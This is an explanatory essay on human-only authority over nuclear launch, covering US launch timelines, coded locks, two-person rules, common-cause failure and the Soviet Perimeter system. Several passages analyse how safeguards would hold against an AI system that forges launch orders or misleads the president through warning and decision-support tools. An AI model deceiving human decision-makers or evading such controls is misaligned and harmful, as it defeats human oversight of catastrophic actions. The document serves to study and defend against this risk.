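# Human-only authority over nuclear launch as a safeguard against AI

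## How a nuclear launch is ordered, and where AI could enter

Human-only authority over nuclear launch is the principle that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States wrote a version of it into its nuclear policy in 2022, and US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on it in November 2024. No law binds any nuclear-armed state to it, as Cortino and Murphy point out in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

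The argument for human-only launch authority as a safeguard against AI is that if only people can order a launch, no AI system can start a nuclear war by itself, whether or not the system is trustworthy.

The principle applies to nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, which comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. The American system has some 250 components, which the armed services have added piecemeal since the 1950s. It has to meet what Cortino and Murphy call an "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never launch or detonate when the president has not. These two aims conflict. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one whose codes failed to arrive, and a backup command post that can fire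 the missiles after Washington is destroyed is also another possible source of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the decision to the president. The Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The president need not consult anyone and may order a first strike as well as a retaliatory one. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

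Officers below the president can still question a launch order. They have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and a nuclear strike has to satisfy the laws of armed conflict like any other strike. The Congressional Research Service expects that, in practice, doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces), told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called unexpectedly wanting a strike, he would have asked his own operations centre what was going on, and then asked the president. Such questions and consultation take time, and there is hardly any when missiles are on the way.

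Much less is known about how other countries order a launch, but the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, found that the authority appears to rest with one leader in practically every nuclear-armed state. The evidence is strongest for Britain and France. British governments have said publicly that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and published French regulations give the president the power to order it. Russia's published deterrence doctrine also reserves the decision to its president, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the Russian system, like the American one, as serving a single decision-maker. Outsiders do not know whether the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who reportedly also have communications briefcases, must take part for an order to go through. China's arrangements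 are the least clear. Its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, but no public document establishes whether the chairman can order their use alone.

### From detection to launch

Planning for an American nuclear launch begins years before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners turn the guidance into targets and then into ready-made strike options, which lawyers check along the way. The options go into the "black book", which travels with the president in a briefcase called the nuclear football. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, so planners cut it down. A former military aide to Bill Clinton compared the new version to a Denny's breakfast menu.

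The most detailed public timetable for using that menu under attack comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) assumes that Russia launches missiles at minute zero and that the president decides to fire back before they land.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes |
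| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officials alert the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
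| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles fire |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35 to 40 | Submarines begin to fire |

**Detection.** The satellites detect the heat of large rocket engines and send the data directly to ground stations. The stations process it and pass it to the US-Canadian warning command NORAD in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

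**Attack assessment.** Someone then has to judge whether the heat is an attack. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 nuclear handbook, staff combine the sensor data with intelligence, read automated displays of what is in the air, and confirm the displays by voice with the sensor sites. The NORAD commander then personally judges whether the information is valid. The military also wants agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. The official term for this is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). On Blair's timetable, though, the radars report only after the president's first briefing, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president short of time might decide without the radar data.

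The president first learns of the attack through an emergency conference call. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre convenes a formal nuclear decision conference. Around ten senior advisers and commanders are supposed to join. Blair wrote that some had failed to join in time, both in real events and in exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The briefing on options and consequences, including the expected civilian deaths in Russia, lasts about a minute.

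**The choice.** The president can choose a prepared option from the book, wait for the incoming missiles to land, or ask STRATCOM to build a new option. People with planning experience told Knight-Boyle that planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but could not plan one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives during a crisis. Lawyers also have to review any new option.

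**Authentication.** The president then reads a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to prove to the Pentagon that the speaker is the president. The code does not fire the weapons, though many people believe it does. Clinton's card was reportedly missing for months.

The war room converts the president's choice into an emergency action message, an encrypted order of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle says the staff could send it within a minute of hearing the president; Blair's estimate was slightly longer.

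**Execution.** Crews compare the message with sealed codes from their own safes, and in the missile fields two officers per crew turn keys together. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives. Published figures for submarines are twelve minutes (Brown and Lewis, *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*), about fifteen (Knight-Boyle), and as much as twenty (implied by Blair's table). Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

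This timetable is one expert's reconstruction, but other estimates are close. Blair gave the president seven minutes to deliberate, and analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say fewer than ten. The timetable has no slack, since the last American land-based missile leaves its silo at about the minute the first Russian warhead arrives. It also assumes that the missiles come from Russian territory, which takes around half an hour. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might take only fifteen minutes, and on Blair's figures the president would still be deliberating when they hit.

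### Launch on warning

The hurry comes from launch on warning, the policy of firing in response to sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The United States keeps this option under the name "Launch Under Attack", which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, describes as firing land-based missiles after Russia has launched and before its warheads arrive. The option exists because a president who waits may lose the missiles in their silos, which cannot move, and perhaps the means of sending orders. Submarines at sea do not have this problem, and bombers can take off early and turn back.

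Critics say the option risks catastrophe, since US systems gave false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. They also argue that having both a fast option and a slow one strengthens deterrence. The critics have had little effect on the policy. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research centre that publishes declassified documents, the end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman, the American land-based missile.

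Defenders of the option to launch on warning are right that nothing compels a president to fire. But a president who uses it acts on a commander's telephone report, which is based on automated displays, rather than on the knowledge that warheads have exploded.

### Where software acts now, and where AI could be added

Software is already used in most of the chain. It detects the missile's plume, predicts where the missiles will land, draws the displays and encrypts the order. In a missile launch centre, the crew types in the number of a strike plan and the computer does the targeting. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the warning systems semi-automated, meaning machines detect and track while people interpret. Only five steps cannot proceed without a person: the confidence report, the NORAD commander's judgment, the president's choice, sending the message and turning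 the keys.

Most proposals for using AI concern the steps between those points. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in early warning and decision support (software that gathers, summarises or ranks information and options for the person deciding), followed by targeting.

In missile warning, AI is meant to distinguish real launches from false alarms, and to do so sooner. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that AI could also detect faulty sensors.

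AI decision support would be used at the conference. In a study of how to give presidents more time, the Institute for Defense Analyses listed better tools for presenting critical information among the possible improvements. AI could also update target lists as intelligence arrives, which would make it faster to build new options in a crisis. It could route messages around damaged or jammed links faster than any human operator. None of these ideas would have AI replace the president. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, called AI "central" to modernising the system but insisted that final decisions would be left to human judgment.

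It is hard to tell from outside how much of this has happened. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that work was already under way. They pointed to Cotton's statements and to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the US agencies and laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons. The agreements are weak evidence, because they concern research and the testing of models for nuclear risks, not running a command system. A year later Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They knew of work on cybersecurity for NC3, but found that the Pentagon was focused on military planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It had used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in its recent operations in Iran.

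That is less reassuring than it sounds, because most NC3 components serve both nuclear and conventional missions, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. An AI tool that the Pentagon buys for ordinary intelligence analysis could help shape the information that reaches a president in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody decided to put AI into nuclear command. A great deal of new equipment is also on the way. The Congressional Research Service cites a budget estimate of $154 billion for running and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034. Hackers could not reach much of the older equipment because it was not connected to the internet, and some of its replacements will lack that protection.

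### What human control can cover

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated action. A system with a human *in the loop* cannot act until a person approves. A system with a human *on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A system with humans *out of the loop* acts with nobody in a position to intervene. Each phrase applies to a single action, so the steps in a long process can differ in how they involve people. Satellites already detect rocket plumes with humans out of the loop, which is uncontroversial. An American missile crew is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no missile leaves its silo until someone turns a key.

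None of the phrases measures how good the control is. A president with seven minutes and one source of information is as much "in the loop" as one with a week and a room full of dissenting advisers. Diplomats and researchers use "meaningful human control" for the more demanding condition in which the person has the information, time and power to refuse, but they have not agreed on a legal definition.

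"Human control" can also refer to informing the launch decision, making it, or carrying it out. Biden and Xi agreed only on human control of the decision itself. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the policy document that first put the American commitment in writing, went further. According to the Congressional Research Service, it committed the United States to keeping a person in the loop for every critical step in "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the satellites, the assessment, the briefing and any software that ranks the options. A state could automate all of these and still leave the decision to a human, but the president would then be relying on machines to report the attack and select the possible responses.

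"Executing" covers every step after the president gives the order, from the war room's message to the crews turning their keys. This stage is easy to overlook because the argument for human-only authority is about who may legally give an order. The crews in the silos and submarines never hear the president's voice. They act on a short string of characters that passes their checks, whatever its source. Blair knew of one exercise in which STRATCOM, whose job at that stage was to relay the Pentagon's message, sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

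## Two-person rules, codes and locks

Crews will act on any message that passes their checks, so preventing an unauthorized launch depends heavily on those checks. The Pentagon and the armed services added them over several decades, mostly because they feared that an officer might go mad, an ally or a thief might take a weapon, or someone might make a mistake. Nobody in the early 1960s was trying to keep out an AI system, but some of these barriers do so anyway, because a coded lock stops any human or machine that lacks the code.

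### Locks, and who holds the combination

The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks because it had spread the weapons among NATO forces in Europe, including allied units. President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more until plans for locks were under way. According to the National Security Archive, the locks were meant to prevent "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

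In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave Kennedy a list of four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control
- stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission, in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

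Wiesner thought existing measures already gave some protection against a deranged individual. But no lock could fully protect a captured weapon unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, American as well as allied. Wiesner's memorandum put the cost at about $23 million and the completion date at August 1964.

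The device is a permissive action link, or PAL. *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

How well a PAL works depends on how its code is controlled. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire it as before and about as free to do so. The same issue came up in a later argument over the Minuteman missile. Blair claimed that the Air Force used a launch code of eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Pentagon told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the missiles were locked for fifteen years with a code that was not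 secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had certainly been unenthusiastic about locks, arguing that no single device would improve both safety and readiness.

PALs deal with deliberate misuse, and warheads have separate devices to prevent accidental detonation. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that cause a detonation, and two switches called stronglinks control the way through it. One stronglink opens on a signal that stands for a human decision to use the weapon. The other opens when sensors show that the weapon is flying its expected path. Components called weaklinks fail early in a fire or a crash and leave the weapon inoperable. The Pentagon requires the chance of a premature detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a credible accident.

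The signal of intent is the detail that matters for human control, because a person has to enter it and the weapon is not allowed to store it. This is about as close as the public documents come to a human-in-the-loop rule built into hardware. It ensures that a person acts, but the switch also opens if that person is acting on a mistaken order.

Some of the devices work without people. On certain weapons, an "active protection system" destroys critical components when it senses tampering. This automation is easy to accept because the likely result of an error is a broken weapon.

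### The second person

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. While locks keep out people who lack the code, this rule guards against misuse by people with authorised access. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), it is meant to stop anyone acting alone from mishandling a weapon or doing something to it without permission. The same principle applies to codes. Submarine crews, for example, keep the codes they use to check a launch order under two-person control.

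Under the two-person rule, each person must know the task well enough to notice when the other is doing it wrong, so a guard who has never learned the procedure does not count. Both must also pass a screening that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a records check and an interview. Officials reassess them periodically and remove those who no longer meet the standard.

The Department of Defense's directive on nuclear surety also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could get at a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how a weapon might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

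People still break the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2013 the Air Force punished two launch crews for leaving the blast door of their underground centre open while one officer slept. Officers may nap on duty one at a time, but only with the door shut.

### The missile crew and the second vote

Minuteman crews work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, about 60 feet underground. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a launch centre that is now a historic site. When a coded message comes over the loudspeaker, the two officers verify it, open a small red safe, each take out a key, and read the characters of the message aloud to each other. Then they turn their keys together. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both at once.

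In February 2025 the Air Force demonstrated the current sequence to journalists in a replica launch centre. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the crew confirmed every item on a long checklist aloud and that the two operators had to work their switches in unison, using both hands.

The crew's action counts as only one vote, and a missile needs two different votes to launch, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The other vote comes from a second launch centre or an airborne command post. Two officers who had agreed to start a war, or had both misread a message, could not launch a missile by themselves. If the second vote comes from the ground, four officers at two sites have to act.

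Missile crews also need a code from outside, which arrives with the president's order, so a crew that has the keys still cannot launch on its own initiative. Bomber crews likewise need an outside code before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles.

### Submarines

Until 1997, American submarine crews did not need an outside code to unlock their missiles. The Navy defended this for years, arguing that a lock would be redundant because so many people had to take part in a launch. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain, described the old procedure in the Naval Submarine League article "Crimson Tide", which covers what the film of that name got wrong.

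The message had to have exactly the right format, contain a value that matched a sealed one on board bit for bit, and make sense in the circumstances. The captain would then announce the release of nuclear weapons over the ship's loudspeakers, and the executive officer would make a similar announcement over a separate telephone circuit. The weapons crew had to hear both before they could comply.

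In 1992 a federal committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. For submarines, it recommended locking a critical part of the launch system, the captain's key, in a safe that the crew could not open without a combination from outside. A team on shore sets the combination, and no member knows all of it. The crew works out the combination from a value in the launch order. Every missile submarine had the new system by 1 October 1997. PBS NewsHour reporters who later watched a launch drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania reported that the weapons officer held the trigger, so the captain's key alone is not enough to fire.

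According to the Naval Submarine League article, the committee considered the danger of a rogue crew and dismissed it as a fallacy. Lyman gave two other reasons for the safe. With the Cold War over, the committee was willing to give up a little readiness for a lower risk of nuclear war. And a captain who could open the safe would have a second proof that the order was real. Separate organisations create, distribute and install the sealed codes and the combinations, along separate paths, and the two come together only at the highest command centres.

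The committee also studied devices that could destroy American missiles after launch. Technicians already fit explosives for this purpose to unarmed Minuteman test missiles, in case a flight goes wrong. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) found very little public information on what the committee recommended for operational weapons, or on whether the Pentagon acted on it. Large parts of the committee's report are still secret.

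### What a matching code proves

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and eavesdropping agency, generates and distributes the unlock and launch codes, according to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*. Computers have long generated these codes. Vice reported that the machines used from the 1980s until a few years ago, including a workstation and the printer that made the president's laminated card, are now in a museum.

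When the codes in an order match the ones in a crew's safe, the match shows only that the sender had the codes, though crews assume that the order came from the president. Blair (2018) pointed out in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the Pentagon war room and its alternates, such as STRATCOM, hold every code in the message. The war room checks the president's card over the phone before sending an order, and the crews have to trust that it did.

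This procedure is good at catching forged orders, but it cannot catch a bad order from a real president. The officers who turn the keys know which plan to execute and when, but hardly anything about the reason for it. If a president orders retaliation because of a false alarm, every code will match, and all the officers who turn their keys will have done their jobs correctly.

Crews do have a little room for judgment. Submarine crews used to ask whether a message made sense in context, and Blair wrote that if an order arrived without an earlier rise in alert, the boats would surface to confirm it. That would be a valuable check on an unexpected order, but it is much weaker in a crisis. If the forces are already on alert and the warning system is reporting an attack, an order to fire makes sense in context, even if the attack isn't real.

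The two-person rule also does not apply to the president. Opening a safe of launch codes or doing maintenance on a warhead takes two people, but the president alone can decide on nuclear war. Blair noted that, contrary to what many people believe, the defence secretary does not confirm the order. The war room sends it straight to the crews. STRATCOM could then try to cancel it, but would almost certainly be too late. The arrangement has a serious rationale, since it keeps the decision with an elected civilian and allows a quick reply to an attack. Requiring a second person's consent would also let that person block a justified order.

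These barriers therefore protect better against an AI system that tries to forge a launch order than against one that misleads the president. Forging an order would require secret codes and then several trained people to act on it, whereas a misled president would supply the real codes and the crews would carry out the order.

### When both officers make the same mistake

How much a second officer reduces the risk of a wrongful launch depends on whether the two officers' errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew receives an order it ought not to carry out, and that each of two officers would wrongly carry it out with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, the probability that both would do so is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the probability with one officer.

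Now suppose that a tenth of the errors are shared. Perhaps the officers had the same bad training, or the checklist is ambiguous in a way that would trip up anyone. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a simple way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. Here *p* is the chance that one officer fails and β is the share of failures that hit everyone at once:

risk = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

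With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared errors contribute 0.001 and the independent ones 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times what it would be if every error were independent, even though only a tenth of the errors are shared.

Adding more people barely helps. The table extends the calculation to four officers, as when a second launch centre must vote, on the assumption that a shared error affects all four.

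| Share of errors in common | One officer | Two officers | Four officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| One tenth | 0.01 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The share for missile crews could be higher or lower than a tenth, but it is unlikely to be zero. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 Air Force investigators found 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and that the Air Force had decertified 92 officers by the end of the investigations. Officers who share exam answers may well have the same gaps in their knowledge.

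The bottom row describes two officers who see the same convincing falsehood, so the second adds no protection. Even 0.01 is far too optimistic for that case. An officer who receives a false order in perfect format, with valid codes, will carry it out almost every time, because the Air Force trains its officers to do so. The other officer will do the same, as will the crew at the second launch centre, which has received the same message. Better training makes a crew less likely to misread an order, but it also makes them more likely to obey a false one that looks real.

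The engineers who designed the hardware understood that checks should be independent. Warheads typically have two stronglinks with different signal patterns, so that a flaw in one need not defeat the other. The Navy sends its two proofs of a launch order to submarines by separate routes. The warning system is supposed to compare infrared satellite data with radar data for the same reason. But the president's advisers may all be looking at the same assessment, and the crews all receive the same order. The number of people who must agree is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows how many separate sources of information they have.

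### Old hardware as an accidental barrier

The equipment's age provides some unplanned protection. In 2026 Davis told the Senate, on behalf of Air Force Global Strike Command, that its Minuteman III missiles had been on alert for 55 years and its B-52H bombers in service for 64. The president's airborne command centre is a modified Boeing 747 from the 1970s. Much of the older command equipment is not on the internet, so a remote attacker, whether a person or an AI system, has no obvious way in.

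Relying too heavily on this isolation would be a mistake. Isolated machines still need maintenance and spare parts, and designers in the 1970s could not test them against the attacks of the 2020s. Because nobody chose isolation as a safeguard, preserving it may be nobody's job. Someone replacing a worn-out radio could remove it unintentionally.

The United States is modernising virtually all of its nuclear weapons capabilities, most of which date from the Cold War, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Gebara (2026) told the House that the Air Force's part runs from the delivery systems to the command and control architecture. The Air Force owns 70 percent of the Pentagon's nuclear command systems. GAO examined six of the most expensive, including an upgrade to the Minuteman's emergency communications. It found that oversight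 had improved in the short term but said the Air Force still had to manage long-term needs better, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*.

Sentinel, the missile that is to replace Minuteman, is still being restructured after a severe cost overrun, as ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026) reported in July. The E-6B, the aircraft whose crew can cast the second launch vote, is due to fly until 2038. The Navy's new plane will take over only the E-6B's job of relaying orders to submarines. As of January 2026, the Air Force was still looking for something to take over the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service. Crews will probably spend years working with a mixture of old and new equipment.

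Digital equipment can require two people and a code just as the old equipment does. Two key switches 12 feet apart enforce the two-person rule because one person cannot reach both. If a new console counted two approvals in software, the rule would hold only as long as the software was correct, and a single fault might register both approvals at once. In the terms of the example above, β would be 1 for that fault. It is not publicly known whether any new American system works this way. Avoiding the risk requires a deliberate design choice, such as keeping a physical switch for each officer.

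Congress requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command every year. In the defence act for 2022, it also ordered an independent review of ways to prevent "cyber-related and other risks" of unauthorised or inadvertent use. The defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the validation of communication from command authorities". That phrase covers the crew's check of a launch order.

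Encryption can also become less secure over time. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement does not mention nuclear systems or launch orders. That month, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to newer standards faster, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. That risk matters for armed services that keep a missile on alert for 55 years.

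## Perimeter and other systems for automatic retaliation

Codes, locks and two-person rules make it hard to fire a nuclear weapon without an order. But a country whose weapons fire only on an order cannot strike back once everyone entitled to give that order is dead. Automatic retaliation systems are meant to guarantee a counterstrike in that situation, with machines performing some of the steps. The best-known example is Perimeter, usually called the Dead Hand by Western writers, which entered service in the Soviet Union in January 1985. As far as outsiders know, no other country has come as close to letting a machine decide on nuclear war.

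### The fear of decapitation

Soviet planners started work on Perimeter in the 1970s because they feared a "decapitation strike". Such an attack would kill the political leaders, destroy the General Staff and the main command posts, and cut the links to the missile units. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, cites the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks the leaders of so hierarchical a state always worried that everything beneath them would collapse if they died. (Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled Russian businessman and an opponent of President Vladimir Putin.)

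Soviet war plans made the problem worse. According to *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), by Pavel Podvig, who runs a long-standing research project on Russian nuclear forces, Soviet forces from the early 1970s mainly planned to ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate. An American president who launches on warning needs the command system to work for about half an hour, but a Soviet leader who meant to wait needed it to work after the warheads had landed. The Soviet military therefore built many backup channels and reserve command posts. Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one of those channels.

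One of the reserve posts, formally named Object 1335, lies inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. A poster on the history of the military unit there, which Podvig published in translation, dates the first proposals for a post with "absolute" protection to 1975–1980. In 1981 surveyors measured the rock's conductivity and confirmed that radio signals could pass through it. Construction began in 1982.

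### How Perimeter works

When the early-warning system detects an attack, the leaders can start the sequence by issuing what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This allows a launch order to be transmitted later but does not itself launch anything. The command posts then wait for that order from the centre. If it comes, the forces retaliate in the ordinary way.

If the launch order does not come, a reserve post can issue it independently, but only if the post has lost communication with the leadership and has positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a network of sensors that measured radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure to confirm an attack.

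When both conditions hold, the authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in the protected post. They can then order the launch of command missiles, which carry radio equipment in place of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. The surviving missiles in silos then launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedure. Later versions could also send the order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

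The first command missile was based on a silo-launched missile. Engineers then built mobile ones, Gorn and Sirena, which would be harder to destroy. Khodorkovsky reports that another model, Sirena-M, was due for delivery by 2025.

The two conditions give limited protection against error because they can have a common cause. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and also cut off contact with the General Staff, whether the bomb came from an American missile, a terrorist group or an accident with a Soviet weapon. The main protection against a mistaken launch is therefore the preliminary command. An isolated explosion would not allow a launch unless the leaders had already issued that command, in which case only the duty officers' judgment could prevent one.

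### How much of it was automatic

Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, was the first to reveal Perimeter to the public. His source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command and control. Part of the system Blair described ran without people, since the command missiles transmitted an order that other missiles executed by themselves. Yarynich later clarified that people in the protected post still made the final decision, a detail many retellings leave out.

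*The Dead Hand* (2009), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book by *Washington Post* journalist David Hoffman, distinguishes two systems. The Soviet leadership considered but drew back from Dead Hand, a fully automatic system run by computers. The Soviet Union did build Perimeter, in which a few duty officers deep underground would make the decision. Much of the confusion comes from Western writers calling Perimeter "Dead Hand".

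Podvig agrees that people made the decision in the Soviet period, but places less weight on the difference between the two designs. On Podvig's account, the same procedure could in principle run with or without a human decision at the post. Once the leaders had issued the preliminary command, the post would need only confirmation of an attack, with no further human input. Podvig thinks this capability already existed in the 1980s.

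The best evidence on the automatic version is a Soviet memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department. He complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. The table compares that proposal with the system that entered service.

| Step | Perimeter in Soviet service | The automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it on | Leaders, normally after a warning of attack | Leaders, when war seemed imminent |
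| Telling the adversary | No, the system was secret | Yes, officially |
| Confirming the attack | Sensors, with duty officers monitoring | Sensors |
| Ordering the launch | Duty officers | No one, once the conditions were met |
| Sending the order | Command missiles | Command missiles |
| Firing surviving silo missiles | Automatic | Automatic |

The memorandum shows that the Soviet Union was not running Perimeter automatically when Belyakov wrote it, since his complaint would otherwise have made no sense. It is weaker evidence that Soviet leaders considered and rejected automatic operation, because the proposal may have failed through neglect rather than because they found it appalling.

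The automatic proposal would also have switched the system on earlier, which may be as dangerous as removing the officers. In normal operation, the leaders would need a warning of actual missiles before they enabled retaliation. Under the proposal, they would enable it during a crisis, perhaps days before anyone fired anything. Throughout that time, one nuclear explosion that cut Moscow off could have started a full retaliatory strike, with no one in a position to ask where the bomb had come from.

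### Whether the last officer matters

The accounts agree that there was an officer in the bunker, but Podvig doubts that the officer makes much difference. If the job is to issue an order when a set of conditions is met, an operator who turns a key on seeing a red light does about the same thing as a wire from the light to the key. Podvig worries more about the earlier steps, where people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Machines already do much of that work, and a person who follows the machine without thinking adds little.

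This is a good argument, but an incident that Podvig also relates counts partly against it. In the 1970s the command centre of the Soviet missile forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness. The others recognised the message as an error. A machine programmed to raise readiness on receiving a valid command would have done so everywhere. (Podvig's other example of sensible operators is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false.)

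The commanders who ignored the mistaken message, however, could tell that no war was going on. An officer in the Urals who has watched the sensors register explosions and has heard nothing from Moscow has much less reason for doubt. Such an officer might still hold back after noticing that there had been one explosion instead of hundreds, or that a neighbouring command post was still transmitting. In an all-out attack, the officer would do the same thing as an automatic trigger. The officer is probably most useful in odd cases that the designers did not foresee and so could not write into the conditions for launch.

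Another argument is that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which is puzzling if the aim was to deter the United States. Yarynich told *Wired* in 2009 that Perimeter was partly for the Soviet leaders' own benefit. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real, instead of having to fire within minutes because of a radar report.

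If that is right, a dead hand relieves the pressure to launch on warning, which is one of the main dangers in the American system. This is the most persuasive argument for such systems. The benefit depends on the leader trusting the system enough to wait, and on having a way to switch it off after a false alarm. A surviving crew with the authority to retaliate would reassure a leader just as well as a fully automated system.

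### The system today

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, reported from a joint investigation that Russia had greatly expanded Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million documents about Russian military procurement, which the outlet's journalists collected from a public database. Between 2018 and 2024 the military's orders for the mountain complex included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

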